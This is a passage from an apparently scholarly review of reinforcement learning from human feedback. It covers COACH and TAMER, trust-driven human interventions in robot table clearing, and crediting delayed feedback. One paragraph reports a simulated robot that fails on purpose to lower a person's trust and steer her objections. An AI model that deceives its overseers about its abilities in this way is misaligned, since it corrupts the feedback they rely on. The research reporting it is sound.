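| Advantage over the learner's current policy | Floundered for most of training; 14% of runs were still doing badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Best |

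Unsurprisingly, each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The more informative result is that COACH, with one adjustment, coped with all three kinds of feedback, although the third teacher sent exact advantages, which no human can do.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues later showed, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH ignores the discount factor $\gamma$ and so behaves as if distant rewards counted in full. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever the value of $\gamma$. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step $t$ of an attempt by $\gamma^t$ and also applies it to all earlier actions in that attempt. They prove that E-COACH converges when feedback is the task's reward,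 when it is 1 for an action that matches the teacher's intended policy and 0 otherwise, and when it is the advantage. The proof guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, or possibly to a saddle point, where learning can stall before reaching a local optimum.

The proof for advantage feedback shows that E-COACH can add up all later feedback without repeating the mistake that trapped the corridor robot. An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average, so the advantages of later actions average out to zero and only the feedback on the action itself remains.

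The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback is less reassuring because it assumes that a learner which always acts correctly collects 1 at every step forever, so no other behaviour can match it. In the corridor, the feedback stops when the robot goes through the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot one step away earns 1 for finishing, but stepping back (0) and forward (1) forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. A learner that maximises the sum, as E-COACH does, would stay outside. This problem didn't appear in Shah and colleagues' experiment on a ten-by-ten grid, where E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. Q-learning's success with advantage feedback also conflicts with the 2017 result, so how much harm a mismatch does seems to depend on the task and the settings.

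### A robot that unlearned what its trainer praised

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer sent +1, −1 or +4 from a Nintendo Wii controller. A trainer can't respond separately to thirty decisions a second, so the real-time version of COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. It applies each signal to all of them, shifted by about 0.2 seconds to allow for the trainer's reaction time. For +1 and −1, the credit halves with roughly every half second further back. For +4, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at its end.

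A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple: following a pink ball, approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near, and hiding from it. The other two combined simpler parts. In one, the trainer taught the robot to go to the ball and turn away, then taught it to do the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

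TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at both combinations. It tended to forget, so the trainer had to repeat old feedback after teaching something new. The researchers built a small test to show why. They used many rapid presses to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they also trained it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot started driving.

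Suppose the rapid presses had taught TAMER to predict 10 for staying, while it predicted 3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying then counts as evidence against staying, because it lowers the prediction for staying. If that prediction falls below 3, the agent drives forward instead. In COACH, any positive signal, however small, strengthens the action it refers to.

This demonstrates the mechanism well but is weak as a measurement of it. A single co-author, who tapered the rewards on purpose, taught all five behaviours, and the researchers hand-built the camera features for the ball and the cylinder. The failure with the lure also has another cause, since TAMER cannot assign credit to a long series of past actions, whatever the praise means.

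### Deep COACH and the problem of old praise

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced the hand-built features with a neural network that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. The agent had to walk to a gold block in one task and patrol the edge of a room in the other. Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes. The original COACH, working from the same image features, sometimes got stuck on one action regardless of how much feedback it received.

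To get a neural network to learn from so few signals, the researchers first trained the part that processes images on 10,000 screenshots, without any feedback. They also pushed the policy towards keeping its actions nearly equally likely, so that a few signals were enough to change the agent's behavior in a way the trainer could see. They stored each signal with up to ten steps leading up to it, and reused these windows many times.

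This reuse fits the theory poorly. A "good" for the second route is correct while the robot usually takes the first. If it is replayed after the robot has moved on to the third, it pushes the robot back towards a route the teacher would now punish. Arumugam and colleagues correct for old data by weighting each stored action by how likely the current policy is to take it compared with the policy at the time, but the stored signal keeps its old sign. This may matter little over a few minutes of training, but it could matter a lot in a longer session with stages of improvement like those at the junction, which their two tasks don't test.

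Trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, as expected if their feedback reflected the advantage. They did the same with Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER. But the trainers were two of the researchers, so this is weak evidence of how other people give feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block reliably, but on the patrol task it often stopped, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned.

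### Newer evidence on what people compare against

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* presents policy dependence as a finding of the 2017 work. The dog study does show that history matters, but recent evidence on how much it matters elsewhere is mixed.

Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's choices in the card game Set, where a player must find three cards that satisfy a rule on each of four features (*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, 2025). They predicted each person's scores from how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution and on how many features the choice obeyed the rule. On average, these predictions explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores. Neither measure depends on what the robot had done before, so these people seem mostly to have graded each choice on its own.

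That is some evidence against policy dependence, but the setting encouraged fixed grades. The scale ran from "very poor" to "excellent", and the experimenter had told participants that the robot would not adjust during the session. The robot also usually got closer to the solution with each try, so a better choice was often an improvement too, and it is hard to tell which of the two participants were rating.

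Scores given in real time look much less stable. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected them from 50 people across three games and found that near-identical stretches of behaviour received very different scores at different moments, which it treats as inconsistency. Some of this variation could come from teachers responding to a changing learner. But the similar stretches came from the same trajectory, so the learner had less opportunity to change, and noise and wandering attention probably explain a good part of the variation.

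Policy-dependent feedback also requires teachers to notice when the learner improves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from human feedback than to whether people can tell that their feedback improved a policy. A teacher who misses an improvement will keep praising a step the learner has already mastered.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, apply the idea to annotators who compare clips of behaviour. Their feedback model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the annotator imagines the learner will follow after training. They suggest that this imagined policy may resemble what the learner seems to do now, what similar systems have done, or the best the annotator thinks such a system could manage.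 The last possibility would also explain why people in the dog study scolded a dog that hadn't changed.

Dandekar and colleagues then ran a human study and found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple priming was enough to change those beliefs. For example, suppose a risky action leads to a point where a skilled learner wins and a clumsy one loses, while a safe action leads to neither a win nor a loss. The risky action is worth teaching only if the learner will then win more often than it loses. An annotator who underestimates the learner will favour the safe action even when the learner could have won.

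## Doubt about the robot's skill mistaken for a rule about the task

A person who can stop a robot may underestimate what it can do. If she objects as it reaches for a wine glass, she may think it will drop the glass, or she may want the glass left where it is. Doubt about the robot's skill should fade as it gets better at carrying glasses, but a wish about the task will remain however skilful the robot becomes.

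When a person's praise depends on how the learner currently behaves, the learner at least has access to its own policy. An objection that comes from doubt about the learner's skill depends on the person's opinion of the learner, which the learner can't observe.

### Stopping a robot that could do the job

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people to clear a table together with a robot. The table held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either stayed put or stepped in and put the object on the tray herself. The team earned these rewards:

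| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could handle everything on the table, but the participants didn't know that, and inexperienced ones often stopped it when it reached for the glass. The researchers had shown everyone the rewards beforehand, so nobody had reason to think the glass was off limits. We therefore know that the objections came from doubt about the robot's skill.

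Chen and colleagues modelled the doubt in two steps. The person has a level of trust $\theta$ from 1 to 7, which the researchers measured with four questions, such as how far she could count on the robot to do its job. Trust determines $b$, the chance she gives the robot of succeeding with a particular object. She then chooses by the logistic rule, using the return she expects:

$$P(\text{stay put}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b\, r_S + (1-b)\, r_F)}}$$

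Here $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the rewards for success and failure. For the glass, staying put is the better bet only if $b$ is above 75%. For a bottle it is never worse than stepping in. If a person gives the robot the same chance with every object, the formula predicts that she steps in this often:

| Chance she gives the robot | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 60% | 86% |
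| 90% | 29% | 20% | 14% |

In the data, trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or dropped slightly. Stepping in prevents the attempt that might have changed the person's mind, so the doubt can persist.

There is little direct evidence for the model. The model fitted people's choices better than a version in which $b$ never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it has three more parameters, and a standard penalty for extra parameters would cancel nearly all of the gain.

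The experiment with two robots is more convincing. One robot planned as if the person's trust in it were fixed, and it went for the glass first because that was worth most. The other allowed for changes in trust, so it began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, the second robot's partners stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. When 20 people worked with a physical robot, nobody stopped the trust-aware version at the can, and interventions at the glass fell by 71%. Team scores were higher in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004). Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to early successes counting for more. Some people may also have got used to watching by the time the robot reached for the glass.

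### How the doubt becomes a rule

The researchers gave this robot the rewards, so it couldn't mistake doubt for a rule, but a robot that had to learn the rewards from the same objections could. Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of clearing the glass successfully. Her expected return from not stepping in is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, so she steps in 86% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the robot will succeed sets $b$ to 1. It can then explain the 86% only by concluding that clearing the glass successfully is worth −1.8 to her, when it is actually worth 3.

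A better learner considers both explanations. Suppose it starts by assuming a 20% chance that the task forbids moving the glass, a 20% chance that the person only doubts the robot's skill, and a 60% chance of neither. The person objects 90% of the time if either the rule or the doubt is present, and 10% of the time otherwise.

| What the learner has seen | Rule | Doubt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
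| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| One objection | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Two objections | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Two objections, then successes with harder objects, then no objection | 11% | 86% | 4% |
| Two objections, then successes with harder objects, then another objection | 82% | 18% | Under 1% |

The first objections support doubt and a rule equally, and further objections would not separate the two explanations. The robot's successes elsewhere can, because they should reassure a doubter. The table assumes that a doubter objects only two times in ten after watching the robot carry things more difficult than the glass, while someone with a rule objects as often as before.

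If the learner's hypotheses leave out doubt about the robot's skill, and it starts at 25% for the rule and 75% for no rule, it is 96% sure of the rule after two objections. When she later lets the robot take the glass, the learner treats her silence as a probable lapse and is still 75% sure of the rule.

The robot's successes have to be relevant to the skill the person doubts. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or to lose points by taking over the controls. People's ratings of the drone's ability changed a little less when the next task needed the same skill than when it needed a new one (by 0.14 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). So seeing the robot carry bottles should make a person somewhat more willing to trust it with the glass, and seeing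 it carry a thin vase should have a larger effect.

A person's actions after objecting are also evidence of what the objection meant. In the table-clearing task, she put the glass on the tray herself, so she probably did not want it to stay on the table. A learner that records only that she stepped in discards this evidence. But she would also have done this if the household had a rule that only people may touch the good glasses.

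### When the rule outlives its reason

An objection can be right when the person makes it and wrong a month later. If the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass, an attempt is worth −3 points on average, and she should stop it. At 95%, an attempt is worth +2.4. A learner that recorded the objection as doubt about its skill can try again once it has improved, but one that recorded a rule never reaches for the glass, so she never gets the chance to allow it. It would collect 5 of a possible 8 points on this table every time, and nothing in its experience would reveal the mistake.

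A robot can also make the opposite mistake and read a real rule as doubt about its skill. Chen and colleagues' model has no hypothesis in which an object is off limits. If a person really wanted the glass left alone, their robot would build her trust by handling the bottles and then reach for the glass. This error usually comes to light sooner, since she can object again, but she can't object if she has left the room, and an heirloom glass can't be replaced if it breaks.

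A robot that models a person's doubt can also act to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis et al., 2018) extended the work to a simulated robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. The best plan was to reach for the glass at the start, when the person was most likely to stop it. The researchers then also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Now the robot began with the can to see whether she would step in. If she didn't, it deliberately dropped the bottles until she trusted it too little to let it handle the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, against −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. It serves her interests as the rewards define them, but it misleads her about what the robot can do, so her later objections partly reflect the deliberate failures.

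Later planners, including the one in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), kept the assumption that people take over when they lack trust. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reused the same table and rewards but had language models predict whether the person would step in. With the stronger models, its planner performed about as well in simulation as the one built on trust data.

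### Learning what the person believes

All this depends on knowing roughly how much the person doubts the robot. One way to find out is to watch her where her wishes are already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for people who misunderstand how a system responds to their controls. Their method works in two stages:

1. The person performs tasks with known goals. The learner searches for the beliefs about the system under which her actions would have been close to the best available.
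2. The learner holds those beliefs fixed and uses them to infer what she wants in a new task.

Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The researchers inferred the players' beliefs about the game's physics from how they played, and those beliefs described a slower game than the real one. Software then estimated where each player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. The method also learned rewards from misguided behaviour in a simulated grid world, but the researchers did not test that use on people.

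In the table example, the robot would first estimate a person's doubts about its skill from bottles and cans it knows she wants cleared, then interpret her objection to the glass in light of those doubts. Two of the method's conditions fit this case poorly. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, whereas trust changed with every success and failure. It also needs several known tasks, because with only one, a learner can explain any action by supposing that the person believed it would lead straight to the goal. When Reddy and colleagues estimated beliefs and rewards together, the result was better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

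People can also doubt a robot's aims as well as its ability. Chen and colleagues assumed that people and robot shared the same aims, so that trust was mostly about ability. Xie and colleagues varied both a drone's ability and its appetite for risk, and found that people's decisions to take over depended on both. Leaving the drone's perceived aims out of their statistical model worsened the fit about twice as much as leaving out its perceived ability. People who liked risk handed control to a drone they thought liked risk, and cautious people did the reverse. So a person may stop a robot she thinks is capable, even when the task permits the action, because she suspects its aims differ from hers.

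Teachers also have to guess what a learner is able to learn. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang et al., 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin of the same shape, but one version of the learner had no way to represent shape. Teachers misjudged how much of the shape rule it had picked up. When the learner showed its guess before each example, their estimates improved, and they gave more examples of the shape rule until they realised the learner couldn't learn it. A learner that shows what it can and can't do may therefore get feedback that is easier to interpret. But people have to understand what it is showing them, and when a physical robot signalled its guess by looking towards a bin, only 9 of 17 people understood the signal.

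### One objection, many pairs of belief and wish

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the idea to people who evaluate AI systems they can't fully follow. Their starting example is a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. Evaluators watching the video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. If the learner accounted for this belief, it could credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

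In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features. Each feature $\omega$ has a weight $R(\omega)$ for how much she likes it, and her rating of what she observes, $o$, uses the strength $\epsilon_o(\omega)$ she believes the feature has, whether or not she is right:

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_o(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

For the glass, let the features be "cleared" and "broken". A person who gives the robot a 60% chance rates the attempt at −1.8, as before. A learner that sees only the rating has one equation and several unknowns, and all of these fit it perfectly:

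| Chance she gives the robot | Worth of clearing the glass | Worth of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | −9 |
| 85% | 3 | −29 |
| 60% | −2 | −1.5 |
| 100% | −1.8 | Anything |

In the last two rows, she would rather the robot left the glass alone. She has the same belief about the robot's skill in the third row as in the first, so even a learner given that exact belief could not rule out the third row.

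A second rating helps if her belief has changed. Suppose that after watching the robot succeed with harder objects, she gives it a 90% chance of success and rates the attempt at +1.8. If the learner knows both beliefs, the two ratings give two equations with a single solution, 3 for clearing and −9 for breaking. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about what she has seen vary enough that combinations of them reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour.

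They concede that nobody can list a person's features exactly, but show that a richer set works if each of her features is a weighted sum of features in that set. They suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of large AI models. The work is theoretical, and its main results assume that people can give exact ratings.

The learner can fit the ratings exactly even when it is wrong about her beliefs. If it assumes that her confidence in the robot rose from 80% to 95%, it infers that clearing the glass is worth 3 and breaking it is worth −21. These values reproduce both ratings but make the learner far too cautious. It is less likely to get the sign for clearing wrong. As long as her confidence rose and her wishes stayed the same, any values that fit the ratings make clearing the glass worth at least 1.8, so she can't have forbidden it.

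But her wishes may have changed. Perhaps she never doubted the robot and objected because there was still wine in the glass, which she has since finished. The value of clearing the glass would then have gone from −1.8 to +1.8 while her confidence in the robot stayed at 100%. This explanation fits the two ratings just as well. Reddy and colleagues point to a general result on how hard it is to separate a person's errors from her aims by watching her act. In this case the learner could look in the glass or ask her.

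## Feedback that arrives after the action it refers to

At the junction and at the dinner table, the learner knew which action the feedback was about. That is much harder to know when a teacher presses a button while the learner acts several times a second. MacGlashan and colleagues say people usually take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to an event. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made another 6 to 24 decisions by the time a press arrived. Suppose the robot turns towards the ball, overshoots, and is already turning away when the trainer's "good" for the first turn arrives. If it credits each press to its latest action, it will learn to turn away from the ball.

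Credit assignment means deciding which past action a piece of feedback refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human feedback always lags behind the action and may concern one state or the whole sequence the learner has just gone through. The learner's feedback model therefore needs assumptions about both the timing of feedback and its meaning.

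Ordinary reinforcement learning has a harder version of this problem, because a reward at the end of a task might be due to any earlier action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive teacher removes most of the difficulty. The teacher can anticipate where an action leads and respond within a moment, so the learner only has to consider actions from the last second or so.

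### Spreading a press over recent steps

TAMER, the method that picks the action with the most predicted praise, handles the delay with a probability density $f_{\text{delay}}$, which describes how long after an event a teacher's response is likely to come. Take a step that began $u$ seconds before a press and ended $v$ seconds before it. The step's credit is the probability that the press refers to it, which Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, compute as the area under the density between those two delays:

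$$\text{credit} = \int_{v}^{u} f_{\text{delay}}(x)\, dx$$

A step's share of the credit is the integral of the delay density from the shortest to the longest delay that would place the teacher's target inside that step. Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the teacher presses the button at 2.0 seconds, and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The density over that range is 1/0.6, so a step that falls entirely between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds gets 0.2/0.6, or one third, of the credit.

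| Step | Delay if the press refers to this step | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 s | 0.8 to 1.0 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 1.4 s | 0.6 to 0.8 s | 1/3 |
| 1.4 to 1.6 s | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1/3 |
| 1.6 to 1.8 s | 0.2 to 0.4 s | 1/3 |
| 1.8 to 2.0 s | 0 to 0.2 s | 0 |

The latest step gets no credit for the feedback because nobody reacts that fast. Knox and Stone always set the density to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, based on a psychologist's measurements of how long people take to respond in visual search tasks. In their experiments with Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain speed, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds and the density was uniform from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. They didn't need a density for Tetris, where the learner placed less than one piece per second and trainers could respond to each placement.

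The formula assumes that each press refers to exactly one step. Knox and Stone admit that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect it to do little harm because several steps share the credit anyway.

When credit for feedback is shared among recent steps, most of it goes to the wrong ones, and the learner needs repetition to tell which steps deserved it. How well it does this depends on how it uses the credit. The original TAMER compares the feedback with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the recent steps. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version, compares the feedback with each step's prediction separately and weights each comparison by that step's credit. Warnell and colleagues suspect that this better reflects how a person responds to individual actions.

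The original TAMER and Deep TAMER can give quite different results. Suppose the teacher presses +1 whenever the learner does B. The learner does A, B, C in one case and D, B, E in another, and each action gets a third of the credit for that press. If the original TAMER starts with predictions of zero and trains on these two presses until it fits them, it predicts 1.5 for B, which had a share in both, and 0.75 for each of the other four actions. Deep TAMER predicts 1 for all five and needs other feedback, such as a punishment for A, to tell them apart. Neither version can distinguish B from an action that always occurs next to it.

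*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes another variant, which labels each step with the sum of the credited feedback it receives from later presses. With the steps and density in the table, a single press of +1 gives three steps a label of 1/3 each. Three such presses at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 seconds give the step from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds a label of 1. MacGlashan and colleagues ran this variant on the TurtleBot, so rapid presses added up to the high prediction for staying still that a later single press undid.

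### A shift, a fading trace or a pause

COACH, which uses feedback in place of the advantage, assumes that feedback refers to the action taken a fixed number of steps $d$ earlier. On the TurtleBot, $d$ was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. Arumugam and colleagues found that a delay of one step worked for Deep COACH in Minecraft, but their steps lasted just over a second. They say the right value of $d$ depends on the trainer and the task.

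A fixed shift amounts to a delay density with all its weight at one point. If a TurtleBot trainer takes half a second to respond, a shift of 0.2 seconds credits an action about nine decisions too late. The eligibility trace, COACH's fading record of recent actions, softens such errors. At every step, the learner updates the trace $e$, and then uses it to apply whatever feedback $f$ has arrived:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

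The first rule multiplies the old trace by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds the gradient for the action from $d$ steps ago. The second moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the trace. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the action from $d$ steps ago gets full weight, the action ten steps earlier gets 60%, and the action fifty steps earlier gets 8%.

An eligibility trace can't represent the belief that a press probably refers to something three seconds ago and probably not to anything more recent, because its weights only decrease going back in time. The weights also add up to as much as 1/(1 − λ), or 20 full actions here, whereas TAMER's credits add up to 1. A longer trace therefore reaches further back and also gives each press a larger total effect, unless the designer lowers the step size $\alpha$ to compensate.

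Deep COACH computes a separate trace for each of its stored windows. A window contains no feedback except at its last step, so credit never reaches back past the previous press. If a trainer presses "good" on two consecutive steps, the second press's window contains only one step. This suits a trainer who comments on each piece of behaviour once, but if a trainer presses twice for emphasis, the second press reinforces much less of the behaviour.

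One could also slow the learner down until each press clearly belongs to one action. As a rule of thumb, Knox and Stone consider several seconds between steps slow enough and several steps per second too fast. They warn that slowing a simulation may change the task, and that slowing down may be impossible in the physical world, since a helicopter can't pause in flight while the teacher decides. The TurtleBot's trainer could pause and continue training with buttons on the controller, but pressing "pause" is also a reaction, so it comes as late as "good" would have.

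Another way to reduce the delay is to use a faster reaction. Poole and Lee review systems that read feedback from electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, the electrical signal dips 80 to 300 milliseconds later and peaks at 200 to 500 milliseconds. These times vary less than those of button presses, but a robot deciding every 33 milliseconds still makes 2 to 15 decisions before the dip or peak. The learner also needs a classifier to recognise the signal, and the classifier makes mistakes.

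### What a wrong delay setting costs

Warnell and colleagues tested two delay settings with people training an agent to play Atari bowling. The agent acted about 20 times a second. It moved its character up or down the lane, released the ball, and could make the ball spin once after release. Eight people trained an agent with the delay density Knox and Stone had suggested, a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28. It peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds, which is sensible for a reaction time. Nine people trained an agent with a uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds.

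The agents with the uniform density clearly scored better. Warnell and colleagues think this is because trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The sizes of the shares support this. Applying the credit formula to each density, and the same arithmetic to the TurtleBot's ordinary COACH trace, gives the share of each press that reaches actions at different distances in the past:

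| Setting | Actions 0.2 to 0.8 s before the press | Actions 2 to 4 s before the press |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 s | 100% | 0% |
| Gamma (2.0, 0.28) | 62% | 0.6% |
| COACH trace (λ = 0.95, shift of 0.2 s) | 62% | 6% |
| Uniform, 0.28 to 4 s | 14% | 54% |

The gamma density assigned less than 1% of the feedback from each press to the throw. Nearly all of it went to the moments when the ball was rolling or the pins were falling, and the agent could do little or nothing about the result.

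This is the only experiment among these works that changes the delay setting and keeps everything else the same, and it is small. Different people trained the two kinds of agent, they played one game, and Warnell and colleagues compared only two settings because human training time is expensive. They show the gap in a graph without a statistical test. The uniform density may also have done better only because it was wide enough to include the right moment, and one concentrated between 2 and 4 seconds might have done better still. Poole and Lee write that the question of which density is best remains largely unexplored.

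The result shows that feedback can be late for two reasons: the trainer's reaction time, and the time the trainer spends waiting to see what happens. Reaction time is short and similar across tasks, so a designer can look it up. Waiting time depends on how long the action takes to show its effects, which may be seconds in bowling and weeks in a garden. A learner with the gamma density modeled the trainers' reaction time reasonably well but did not account for their waiting time.

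More feedback can correct credit that is spread too widely, but it reinforces credit that falls in the wrong place. When credit is spread too widely, each press also credits irrelevant actions, but these vary from press to press, so the action that is always present can stand out over many presses. Misplaced credit falls on the same irrelevant moments every time, so more presses strengthen the error. Deep TAMER would make this worse because it stores each press with the steps it credits and learns from them repeatedly during the session.

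### A complaint several turns after the mistake

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher makes credit assignment easy, but this depends on her being able to judge an action soon after it happens. They left for future work tasks where behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. People who talk to chatbots often face these conditions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to sort out her expenses. In its second reply, the chatbot reads "03/04" as 3 April when she meant 4 March. The next three replies add categories, totals and a chart, all correct given that reading. After the fifth reply, she writes, "The March total is too low."

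A learner that applies the user's message to the latest reply will learn to avoid a good chart. Shifting the feedback back by a fixed amount doesn't help, because the delay depends on when she looked at the totals. The learner can use a delay density over turns instead of seconds. Suppose it assumes that each reply is half as likely to be the target as the one after it. The second reply then has only a 6% chance of being the target.

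Her message also contains words, which a button press doesn't. The learner can combine the two:

$$P(\text{mistake in reply } k \mid \text{complaint}) \propto P(\text{delay of } 5-k \text{ turns}) \times P(\text{words} \mid \text{mistake in reply } k)$$

If she is ten times as likely to complain about a month's total when the mistake was in the reply that read the dates, the chances change like this:

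| Reply | From the delay alone | From the delay and her words |
|---|---|---|
| 1: asks for the file | 3% | 2% |
| 2: reads the dates | 6% | 41% |
| 3: adds categories | 13% | 8% |
| 4: adds totals | 26% | 16% |
| 5: draws the chart | 52% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how far a few words can shift a strong assumption about timing. The learner could also test its guess by reading the dates the other way and adding up March again. If the total now looks right to the user, the guess is confirmed. Most conversations don't allow this kind of check. If she reports that the chatbot's advice about her sister made things worse, for example, the learner can't rerun the week to test its guess.

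It is less clear how much blame the third, fourth and fifth replies deserve. On the advantage reading, they get roughly zero if the learner normally builds on whatever dates it already has, because they were no worse than usual. If it normally rereads the file and notices that March looks thin, they were worse than usual and get some of the blame. A late message may also not be a complaint. "Make it shorter" after five replies may mean that they were all too long, or that she has just decided to put the text on a slide.

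### One verdict on a long task

Chat users can respond after each reply, but someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program may come back only after it has taken 200 steps of reading files, editing code and running commands, and say only that the program still doesn't work.

The ordinary COACH trace, with $\lambda = 0.95$, gives a step 100 places from the end 0.6% of the weight of the last one, so a complaint about a mistake made halfway through a 200-step run would mostly penalize the closing summary. The longer trace that MacGlashan and colleagues attached to their +4 reward, with $\lambda = 0.9999$, gives that step 99%, which spreads the feedback almost equally over the run. This worked on the TurtleBot because nearly every action in the lured sequence was worth repeating. But one bad edit can ruin a run in which the other 199 steps were fine, and a complaint spread over the whole run then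 mostly penalizes steps that didn't cause the failure.

Spreading a verdict over every step of a run is a better mistake than blaming the final steps. If the verdicts reflect how the task turned out, and the learner compares many runs, the good steps will appear in both successful and failed runs, and their praise and blame will tend to balance out. But this can take many runs. Suppose that skipping the tests before a certain edit lowers the agent's chance of success from 70% to 50%, and that runs are otherwise alike. The difference between the two success rates reaches twice its standard error only after about 46 runs with the tests and 46 without. If the user had commented directly on the skipped tests, and such comments are right nine times in ten, two of them would have given odds of 81 to 1 that skipping the tests was a mistake.

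The agent could ask for a verdict every 20 steps, which narrows the search for the step responsible from 200 steps to 20. But the person giving feedback can only judge what is visible by then. If the agent makes a bad edit at step 30 and nothing breaks until step 150, she will approve the work at steps 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The approval at step 40 covers the bad edit, while the complaint at step 160 covers only steps 141 to 160.

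## Teachers who stay silent

A teacher may stay silent even when the learner moves slowly enough for her to comment on every action. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of *Pac-Man*. The character paused after each move so that the volunteers could press "correct action" or "bad action". On average, they pressed neither button 30% of the time.

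The learner also needs an assumption about what silence means. When a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, silence means the dog got it wrong, but when a driving instructor comments only on mistakes, it means the pupil is doing well.

### Which actions teachers comment on

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes two studies in which people trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Teachers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought it had learned the task or never would. The volunteers were students and members of online dog-training communities. In the first study, 71 of the 126 people trained at least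 one dog to the end, as did 26 of the 43 in the second.

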